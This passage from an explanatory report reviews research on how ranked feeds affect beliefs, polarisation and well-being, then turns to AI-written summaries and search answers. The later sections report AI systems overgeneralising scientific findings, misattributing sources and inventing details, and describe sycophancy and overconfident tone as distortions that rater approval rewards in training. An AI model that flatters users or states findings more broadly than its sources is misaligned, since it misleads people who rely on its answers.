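A single item had a small effect in these experiments. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, likewise concludes from a number of experiments that misinformation has a small average effect on people's intentions. The size of the audience therefore matters a great deal. The Facebook study doesn't show how much of the audience for the doctor's story was due to Facebook's ranking, since people also shared the story with one another because it was alarming.

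### Misjudging what other people think

A feed consists largely of other people's remarks, so it also shapes beliefs about what others feel and consider acceptable. The reader may see an unrepresentative set of remarks and may also misread individual ones.

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) measured the second error in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*. In 2020, they used software to find people tweeting about American politics, and messaged them within 15 minutes to ask how outraged they had felt while writing, on a scale from 1 to 7. Other people then read the tweets, without the writers' names, and judged how outraged the writers had been. In three studies, readers rated the outrage about 0.6 points higher than the writers did. They did not overestimate happiness.

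The more readers used social media to follow politics, the more they overestimated outrage, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. The researchers suspect that such readers have come to expect outrage. They could not fully rule out that people posting write more angrily than they feel, in which case the readers had understood the words correctly.

In two further experiments, which come closer to testing the effect of selection, the team built two artificial feeds from the collected tweets. Tweet authors had reported the same amount of outrage in both feeds, but one feed contained the tweets whose outrage readers had overestimated most. The figures below show how participants judged the network behind each feed.

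| Judgement about the network | Feed of overestimated tweets | Other feed |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Warmth towards its own political side (0 to 100) | 75 | 56 |
| Warmth towards the other side (0 to 100) | 16 | 48 |

Participants who saw the first feed also thought it more acceptable to post outraged tweets in that network. They rated the network's anger half a point higher than the 5.3 average its tweets received when people judged them one at a time. The angriest tweets seem to have influenced the rating more than the rest. A reader of the town feed might therefore overestimate hostility in three ways, by seeing too many hostile posts, reading each as angrier than its author was, and giving the angriest ones extra weight.

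These experiments show that changing which real tweets people see gives them a very different idea of a group, but not that the idea is wrong. As Brady and colleagues acknowledge, they knew what each author had felt but had no true figure for the network as a whole. Participants also had only a handful of strangers' tweets to go on.

The full set of posts on a platform can misrepresent its users, because some people post far more than others. Iyer summarises a study of 664,391 registered American voters on Twitter during the 2020 election campaign. It found that 0.3% of them, or three in every 1,000, shared 80% of the links to fake news sites. At most about 7% of these "supersharers" appeared to be bots, and the researchers attribute most of the volume to people retweeting by hand. Someone who saw such links every day could easily believe that hundreds in every 1,000 voters agreed with the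 stories.

Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel make this argument in general terms in *Inside the Funhouse Mirror Factory*, a 2024 review. A small number of extreme and very active users produce much of what people see, so opinions online look more extreme than people's actual opinions. Moderates may then assume they are in the minority and keep quiet, which leaves even fewer moderate posts for others to see. Psychologists use the term *pluralistic ignorance* for cases where most members of a group privately reject a view but think the others hold it. The review draws on other people's findings, and its last step, that moderates fall silent, is the least certain. Brady and colleagues raise the same possibility, but they measured participants' beliefs about a network, not whether anyone fell silent or joined in.

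### Crime news and personal feeds

Newspapers and television had a selection effect long before anyone ranked posts. Editors report burglaries and ignore quiet nights, and, as Enke remarks, nobody reads a headline saying there was no terror attack in Afghanistan today. Crime in the United States fell during most of the period since 1993, but in most Gallup polls over that period, at least 60% of Americans said that it had risen nationally in the past year. Fewer thought that it had risen where they lived. This would fit with people correcting the news with their own experience where they have any, though it could also reflect a general tendency to think that things are worse elsewhere.

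The evidence that the news causes such beliefs is weaker. In the 1970s the communication researcher George Gerbner found that people who watched a lot of television were more likely to see the world as dangerous. Critics who reanalysed the data found that much of the link disappeared after accounting for other differences between heavy and light viewers, such as where they lived.

Curation systems change the problem partly because they have far more material to choose from. A local editor who wanted to make the town look angry would soon run out of quarrels to report. At Twitter's 500 million posts a day, a view that appeared in one post in a million would still appear 500 times, enough to fill anyone's feed. A ranker can select true items from a pool that large to support almost any impression.

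Readers of a crime page also expect news to be unusual, and few people think a front page shows an ordinary day. A feed looks more like a crowd talking, so it is natural to treat it as a sample of what people are like. *Morality in the anthropocene*, a review of research on moral behaviour online, notes that people are more outraged by immoral acts they learn about online than by those they witness in person. The review infers that the online acts are more extreme. That is likely, but the same act might also provoke more outrage online, where angry comments surround it.

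Personalisation means that *k* differs between readers. If 5% of posts are hostile, a reader whose feed has a *k* of 2 sees 10% hostile posts, while one whose feed has a *k* of 8 sees 30%. It can also differ by subject. Suppose 5% of each party's posts are hostile, and a feed applies a *k* of 8 only to hostile posts from the party its user dislikes. The user will find 30% of that party's posts hostile, but only 5% of their own party's. A supporter of the other party may see the reverse, and both can support their impressions with genuine screenshots.

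It is harder for outsiders to check whether a personal feed gives a false picture than whether a newspaper does. Every buyer of a newspaper gets the same front page, so a critic can count its crime stories and compare them with police records. Each user of a personal feed sees a different selection, so a count from one feed doesn't show what other users saw.

*Social media and moral panics* goes further and argues that feeds narrow what people see, because users and algorithms now make choices that professional editors used to make. The paper doesn't measure this narrowing, and its argument fits poorly with the YouTube studies, in which viewers' own choices explained much of the partisan viewing. Personalisation can also reduce the distortion. Someone who never replies to quarrels should see fewer of them, whereas a newspaper gives all its readers the same amount of crime coverage. To find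 out which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare what each user saw with the full pool of posts and with a feed that was the same for everyone. Platforms hold most of the records needed for this comparison.

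## What experiments show about effects on attitudes and well-being

A feed can distort people's picture of the world without changing their politics or making them unhappy. To test for either effect, researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen participants and leave the others' alone. The two groups are alike on average before the change, so if their answers to a later survey differ by more than chance would explain, the change in the feed is the likely cause.

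The largest experiment of this kind, on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, found no effect on political attitudes, but two later experiments on X found effects. The teams changed different things and asked different questions, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to work with outside academics. Andrew Guess of Princeton University, 16 other academics and Meta's researchers recruited 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. From late September to late December, a randomly chosen part of each group saw a chronological feed while the rest kept the usual ranking.

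The change greatly affected what people saw and did. *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an account by Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends.

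The researchers had predicted that a chronological feed would reduce polarisation over political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. They found no significant change in issue polarisation, political knowledge or affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

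Such a result does not rule out effects on affective polarisation below about 0.03 standard deviations, which were too small for the experiment to detect. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro estimate that affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or 0.026 a year. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect as large as a year's growth in polarisation, but probably not a much larger one.

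Two companion experiments on Facebook also found no effect on polarisation. One cut content from sources that shared people's politics by about a third. The other removed all reshared posts for three months. Its participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but also ended up knowing less about current events. Guess explains that more reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

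Critics questioned how independent the project was. The academics chose the questions and had final say over the papers' content, and Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. But Meta decided whether the project would exist, and the project's official observer, Michael Wagner, called the arrangement "independence by permission".

### The emergency changes

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (September 2024) raised a more specific objection. They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, which it called "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes altered the ranked feed that served as the comparison, and the published study did not report them.

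Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after election day and stayed low until March 2021. The emergency changes might explain much of the ranked feed's advantage.

As a rough estimate, if the chronological feed had 100 units of untrustworthy content, the ranked feed had about 59. Without a 24% drop, the ranked feed would have had about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), which is 22% less than the chronological feed instead of 41% less. The true correction is probably smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. On these figures, the objection reduces the difference Guess and colleagues found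 by roughly half at most, and the ranked feed still has less untrustworthy content.

*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 changes, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Facebook demoted posts that its software flagged as possible hate speech or incitement, in proportion to the software's confidence score. It also demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud, and publishers with low scores for news quality. The company ended the keyword measure on 30 November and the hate-speech measure in early December, then restored both after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. So the comparison group's feed changed more than once during the experiment.

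Guess and colleagues stand by their results. They replied that they had presented the findings more cautiously than Meta did when citing them, and they had written in the paper that a different ranking system might give different results. That answers the charge of overclaiming, but readers of the paper couldn't tell that Meta had changed the ranking partway through the study.

The dispute is mainly about what people saw. It also matters for the findings on attitudes, because the experiment may have compared a chronological feed with a version of Facebook's ranked feed that the emergency measures had made calmer than usual. Nobody outside Meta can rerun the experiment with the ordinary ranking.

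### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, which didn't need X's permission because X let users choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited American users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of these users, 4,965 finished the study, and 85% of those who finished said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

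Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off, whereas the Meta experiment tested only switching it off.

The table shows the results for all four groups as percentages. The row on policy priorities shows what share of a person's priorities, on average, were issues Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

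| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed with algorithm | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
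| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

People who switched the algorithm on became more conservative on all three political questions. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention. The results are imprecise because only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed. On the question about the Trump investigations, the increase could plausibly be from 0.8 to 10.2 percentage points.

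Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on these views. The group that started with the algorithm was three times as large as the group that started without it, so an opposite effect of the same size would almost certainly have been detectable. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed people more conservative posts (17% against 15%), more posts from political activists (27% against 22%) and far fewer from news organisations (11% against 27%). People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. Even a chronological feed would then have shown them 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it showed people who had never switched, according to an estimate from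 a smaller sample. People who have used the algorithm for years presumably already follow such accounts and keep seeing their posts after switching it off.

The table gives this explanation some support. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on held much the same views as people who had used it all along. But no participant switched it on and then off again, which would have tested the explanation directly. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also be unusually easy to influence with new material, or have some other trait that the survey missed. They were slightly older and better educated than the others, but the results held after the researchers adjusted for such differences.

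The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with little movement among Democrats, but the sample is too small to be sure. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests the shift was a by-product of ranking by engagement. In his view, the most engaging political posts on X in 2023 happened to be conservative, and the same kind of ranking could push people in another direction elsewhere.

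A feed's effects can also change over time on one platform. The modelling study *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) likewise finds that a chronological feed reduces engagement on average, but estimates that it increases engagement in about a third of months. A trial of a few weeks might fall in an unusual period.

### Changing only the hostile posts

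Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues targeted just one kind of post in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds as they loaded.

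The extension worked as follows:

1. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices or political violence, and opposition to cooperation between the parties.
2. It labelled a post hostile if the text showed at least four of the eight. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.
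3. For three days, the extension changed nothing.
4. For the next seven days, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) in small surveys in the feed and in a survey after the experiment. They also rated their emotions.

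| Outcome (difference from control group) | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth to the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth to the other party, in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate a change of two degrees, which took a week, with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. By then, the effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant. The size of the effect on warmth is also uncertain. For the group that saw fewer hostile posts, the margin of error puts it between 0.2 and 4.1 degrees.

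The two groups changed by similar amounts, which is somewhat odd because the first saw 91% less hostile content than its control group, while the second saw only 23% more. The inserted posts may have been unusually effective because they came from other participants' feeds and agreed with the user's own politics. The similarity may also be due to chance.

About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no change in their experience of X, so few can have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The changes did not significantly affect how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted posts, although the researchers say a larger study might have found small differences.

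The experiment shows how hostile posts affect the people who see them, but not how many of these posts a platform's ranking supplies. Political posts drew more engagement than others, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Other studies have measured what rankings supply. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* found that polarising posts were 32% more common in X's ranked feed than in its chronological one. A study of Bluesky during the eight weeks around the 2024 election, reported by Northwestern University (2026), also found that engagement-based ranking amplified moralised, emotional and toxic political posts.

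### Why the results differ

The studies mostly agree where they tested the same thing. Two teams switched off a platform's algorithm, and neither found an effect on political attitudes or affective polarisation. The political shift appeared only when people switched an algorithm on. Researchers could not test this on Facebook in 2020 because the platform had no large group of users on a chronological feed.

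The studies also measured different outcomes. People's feelings about the parties tend to be long settled, whereas many had thought little about the Trump investigations before 2023. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that stable attitudes rarely respond to short-term changes in a product. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), a week-long comparison of X's two timelines, similarly found that people's behaviour changed more than their attitudes and beliefs about the platform and the news they saw there.

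The platforms also carried different material. Political posts made up about 14% of what the Facebook comparison group saw in 2020, and nearly half of what Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X. Only about 3% of what the Facebook group saw was uncivil. The chronological feed reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, so the effects of these changes on polarisation may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile posts without these side effects.

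Switching on X's algorithm in 2023 did not increase affective polarisation. An increase would be expected if X's ranking shows people about a third more polarising posts, and 23% more hostile posts cooled feelings by two and a half degrees. The studies behind these two figures define such posts differently, and X's ranking in 2023 may have been milder than the one the later audit measured. People may also get used to hostile posts within seven weeks, in which case a one-week trial would overstate the lasting effect. A longer version of the Piccardi experiment could test this, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge has since run alternative rankings for six months.

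### Well-being: using social media at all

Most of the evidence on well-being comes from studies that compare using social media with not using it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of curation. A person who leaves Facebook loses the ranked feed, but also friends' messages, holiday photographs, advertisements and a way to pass the time.

In the best-known deactivation trial, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to leave the platform for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The users gained about an hour a day and their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news. In a much larger trial, part of the Meta project, researchers had people leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election and compared them with people who left for one week. Emotional well-being improved by about 0.06 standard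 deviations among Facebook users and 0.04 among Instagram users.

Smaller trials have produced conflicting results. A 2024 review by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Critics replied that he had mixed trials long enough for the benefits to appear with trials lasting a day or so, in which people may simply miss their phones.

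Some evidence suggests that social media can harm mental health without any ranking. Facebook spread from one American college to the next in 2004 and 2005, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that didn't yet. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook didn't introduce its News Feed until September 2006, so an engagement-ranked feed can't have caused this. The researchers' preferred explanation is that students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

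Evidence on younger teenagers is mostly correlational. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that the use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. This doesn't show that technology use affects well-being, because unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online.

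Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media harmed a generation, objects that such averages combine boys with girls and television with Instagram. He finds stronger links among girls who use social media heavily. He also argues that a girl who quits alone may feel worse because her friends are still there, even if they would all feel better quitting together. Trials that take one person at a time off social media cannot test the effect of quitting together.

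### Well-being: changing the ranking

Far fewer studies have both changed the ranking and measured well-being. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on life satisfaction. Judging by the margins of error, turning it off could have improved well-being by at most about 0.03 standard deviations, a third of the gain from leaving Facebook in 2018. The estimate for turning it on is less precise because that group was smaller, so well-being could have fallen by as much as 0.1 standard deviations.

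Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, which fits Milli and colleagues' earlier finding that ranking tweets by engagement made readers angrier. But people's moods recovered, and a bad mood that lasts an evening is a much smaller harm than depression.

All these ranking experiments recruited adults and focused on politics, so they provide little evidence about the case that worries parents most, a feed that shows a 14-year-old more dieting videos because she lingers on them. To test this, researchers could randomly assign teenagers who use the same app to different rankings and follow their mental health for months. Making anyone's feed worse would be unethical, but a trial could reduce such videos for some users, as Piccardi and colleagues did with hostile posts.

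### The case that the harms are overstated

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2024) read the research as showing that the average user sees little false and inflammatory content, and that most of the exposure is among a small fringe who already want such material and look for it. They argue that public debate overestimates how much the average user sees, and is also wrong to hold algorithms mainly responsible for showing it and to treat social media as a main cause of wider problems such as polarisation.

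On Twitter during the 2016 election, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources, according to a study by Nir Grinberg and colleagues. Large totals can also mislead when they are reported without how much else people saw. Facebook said in 2017 that posts by Russian operatives may have reached 126 million Americans, but also that these posts were about one in 23,000 of the items in people's feeds. The figure of 140 million Americans a month who saw posts from troll farms in 2019 needs the same caution, because it includes anyone who saw at least one post.

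Trends over time also give sceptics a reason to doubt that social media is the main cause of polarisation. Between 1996 and 2012, polarisation in the United States grew fastest among older people, who were least likely to use the internet. From 1980 to 2020, affective polarisation rose in some wealthy democracies and fell in others, although people in all of them came to use the same platforms. But the American figures end before Twitter began to rank its feed, so they are better evidence about the internet in general than about ranking.

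The claim about algorithms now looks weaker than it did in 2024. It drew on studies of YouTube and on the Meta experiments, which Bagchi and colleagues disputed a few months later. Gauthier and colleagues have since found that ranking on X has a political effect. They classified posts by political leaning and type of account, not by accuracy, so their study can't show how much false posts contributed.

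Budak and colleagues also measure harm mostly by how often people see false or extreme content. One of their co-authors, Duncan Watts, also co-wrote the Facebook vaccine study, in which unflagged stories did far more damage than flagged falsehoods. Low exposure to falsehoods doesn't show that the selection of true items is harmless.

The sceptics still want companies held accountable for what reaches the fringe of users, where exposure is highest and real-world harm is most likely.

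### What short trials miss

The average effect can be small even when a small share of users is seriously harmed. Suppose a ranking system makes 2% of its users worse off by a full standard deviation, which is a large effect, and does not affect the rest. On a platform with 200 million users, four million people would be badly affected, but the average effect would be only 0.02 standard deviations. The Meta experiment, with 23,000 Facebook users, could not reliably have detected an effect that small on affective polarisation.

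Researchers could find those people if they knew which groups to test separately, such as teenagers with eating disorders. Irene Beyens and colleagues (2020) looked for differences between individuals without running an experiment. They asked 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day for a week how they felt and whether they had used social media. After browsing passively, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt neither better nor worse, and 10% felt worse. An average would have shown almost no change. The sample was tiny, though, and a teenager who browses when already bored or sad will look like someone harmed by browsing.

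Trials of individuals also leave out the influence people have on one another. When Gauthier and colleagues changed one person's feed, that person's friends, favourite journalists and elected politicians kept theirs. To see how much this could matter, suppose a change of feed moves each person's opinion directly by *d*, and each person also moves by a fraction *s* of the average movement among the people around them. If everyone's feed changes, the total movement *m* satisfies

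**m = d + s × m, so m = d / (1 − s)**

If *s* is 0.5, changing everyone's feed has twice the effect a trial would measure, and if *s* is 0.8, it has five times that effect. If people react against those around them, *s* is negative and the trial overstates the effect. Nobody has measured *s* for political attitudes on a large platform. To do so, researchers would have to assign whole towns or groups of friends to the same feed, which requires the platform's help. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that platforms rarely give it.

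The same problem affects the supply of posts, since people with a chronological feed in 2020 still read what political parties and publishers had written for the ranked feed.

Another limit is that seven weeks, though long for an experiment, is a short time for political opinions to change. Over years, small effects might accumulate, or people might adapt and return to where they started. An experiment on adults who have already used a platform for a decade may also start too late to detect the effect, as the asymmetry on X suggests.

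An effect can be politically important and still too small to measure. In 2020 Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each. In the X experiment, the margins of error for people who switched the algorithm on were about four to six points either way. A ranking system could therefore change enough votes to decide an election that close without a trial of that size detecting the effect.

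## Summaries and answers written by AI systems

A feed selects posts without changing them, while an AI assistant also rewrites what it selects. Someone who looks up a medicine may now read one paragraph instead of a list of ten links. That paragraph can mislead because of its sources, the passages the software took from them, or its own wording.

### From sources to an answer

An assistant can answer from what it learned in training, but for news and research it often searches first. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above many of its search results, work this way.

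Take a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. Over 26 weeks, a weekly dose controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes, but it had no effect on their body mass index. Suppose a parent asks an assistant what helps a teenager with the condition. The answer takes shape in four steps, and each can distort it:

1. The software retrieves pages. If it finds three about dulaglutide and none about diet, the answer will probably recommend dulaglutide. It also can't find trials that researchers never published because they showed no benefit.
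2. It selects passages that match the question. The sentence about blood sugar matches well, but a paragraph on who was excluded from the trial may not.
3. A language model condenses the passages, and details such as the dose and the 26 weeks are easy to cut.
4. The model phrases the result. "Was better than a placebo in this trial" can become "is effective".

The first two steps are invented here, but the last two happened. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, gave the trial's abstract to Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, which called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. A parent who reads this can't tell that the trial compared the drug with a placebo, that the result covers only half a year, or that body mass index didn't change. The trial's conclusion was about blood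 sugar and didn't call the drug safe.

Retrieval is harder to study because companies don't publish how it works. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches from the United States in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 Overviews. Almost 30% of the websites cited in an Overview did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. On a standard measure of credibility, the cited sites scored better on average than the first page as a whole, but slightly worse than its top three results.

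### Plain errors and rewarded distortions

An invented citation is an error that neither the developer nor the user wants, and removing it should improve the system's score on any sensible test. Leaving out a detail such as "26 weeks" is different, because it makes the answer shorter and more confident, and people may rate such answers highly. If removing a fault would lower the system's score, the fault helps the system meet its objective, and better engineering alone won't remove it.

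The boundary isn't sharp, because a user who never opens a cited page can't tell a real citation from a false one and may approve of a false one too.

### Overgeneralised science

Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals, and compared 4,900 summaries with the originals. They counted a conclusion as *generalised* if it did at least one of three things:

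- described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- reported a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

The table shows the share of texts with such a conclusion for 100 medical abstracts. The "accuracy" prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
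| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. The reason is unknown, but the researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have led the models to produce it. Models produced far fewer generalised conclusions at a lower "temperature", the setting that controls how random their wording is.

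The researchers also had summaries of the full articles written by medical experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*. These were no more general than the articles, while the odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries. However, the experts wrote for other doctors, and a university press office might have done worse.

Some of the paper's figures are easy to misread. Its table shows that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were about four and a half times as likely as the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion. The text says 39 times, which is impossible when a fifth of the abstracts already had one. The 39 is a ratio of *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The paper also says that Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals and recommends Claude for this work. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost exactly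 as badly as ChatGPT-4.5, whose result just reached statistical significance while Claude's fell just short.

The test is also strict. A model failed if it wrote that coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats when the finding was that it "did not", a change few readers would notice. The researchers did not check whether the broader claims were true.

The researchers suggest that models overgeneralise because the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. Training would then reward overgeneralisation, but the researchers did not test this explanation. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a follow-up, suggests another possible cause, that models overestimate the credibility of sweeping scientific claims. Nobody seems to have repeated the original test on the models of 2026.

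### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a larger test on news, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and judged more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025.

The EBU/BBC report found a significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. According to The Sofia Globe, 20% had major accuracy problems, including made-up details and outdated information. Most of these problems look like plain errors. The EBU/BBC guide to the findings also lists an over-confident tone and sycophancy, which are more likely to be traits that users reward.

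Gemini's results raised the average. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming each of the four supplied a quarter of the answers.

The broadcasters were not neutral judges, since assistants use their work and compete for their audience. The EBU is also pressing regulators to act. The study did not measure how often human journalists make comparable mistakes. For questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC test to 37%, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

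In the best measurement from 2026, Xu and colleagues broke the AI Overviews they had collected into 98,020 claims and used software to compare each with the cited pages. Of these claims, 11.0% lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed about the rest of the unsupported claims. Among claims about health, about 5% lacked support.

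The true figure is probably lower. The software did not read cited posts on social media, and live information such as temperatures had often changed before it checked. If all the doubtful claims in Overviews that cited social media were correct, the rate would be about 5.3%.

The 11% is a share of claims, while the EBU test counted whole answers, so the two results don't show that Overviews are four times as reliable as the assistants. An Overview typically makes about 12 claims, and 58% of Overviews contained at least one that lacked support. The software also checked only what an Overview said, so a summary that left out every caveat could pass if each remaining sentence appeared somewhere in the sources.

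### Fewer visits to the sources

These faults would matter less if people went on to read the sources, but few do. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only about 1% of visits to pages that had one. The gap between pages with and without Overviews remained after adjusting for the wording of searches, but Google shows Overviews more often for some kinds of question than others, so the study can't show what caused it.

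*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension. For a random group, the extension hid the Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. In searches that triggered an Overview, people clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results per search when it was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible, a fall of 38%. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the fall at 39.8%. They also report that citations within Overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks.

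People who lost the Overviews rated the ease of finding information and the quality of the results as highly as people who kept them. This suggests that people with Overviews did not click less simply because they found what they wanted sooner, since losing the Overviews should then have lowered the ratings. The survey covered people's experience and did not test what they had learned, so it doesn't show which group was better informed.

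The effect on a single website can be much smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions before and after Overviews reached all American users in May 2024. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the whole loss, their visits fell by about 13%.

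Chatbots seem to send even fewer people to other sites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. But people also use ChatGPT for tasks that don't require a source, such as writing letters or code.

Publishers could lose income as well as readers when AI systems summarise their pages. Xu and colleagues found that at least half the pages cited in AI Overviews carry advertising, which earns less when fewer people visit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan raise the possibility that publishers will then produce less, leaving assistants with less to summarise, but they did not measure this.

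*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) concludes that AI answers on The Washington Post's site spread readers' attention over more varied material and also increased the amount they read in common. The study analysed an experiment in which the newspaper showed AI answers to some of the 37,561 readers who searched its site in autumn 2024. Unlike Google, the Post was sending readers to its own pages, and each answer cited up to five of its articles.

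Clicks on sponsored links stayed the same in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, so Google's own advertising did not suffer. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan report that Google has begun to place advertisements in Overviews. Xu and colleagues found none inside the Overviews they collected, but few of their searches were about things to buy. None of these studies tested whether advertising changes what an answer says. They also cover only answers to questions that people asked, not personal briefings that an assistant sends out on topics it has chosen itself.

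### Training for approval

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is the clearest case of a rewarded distortion. It follows from how developers train assistants.

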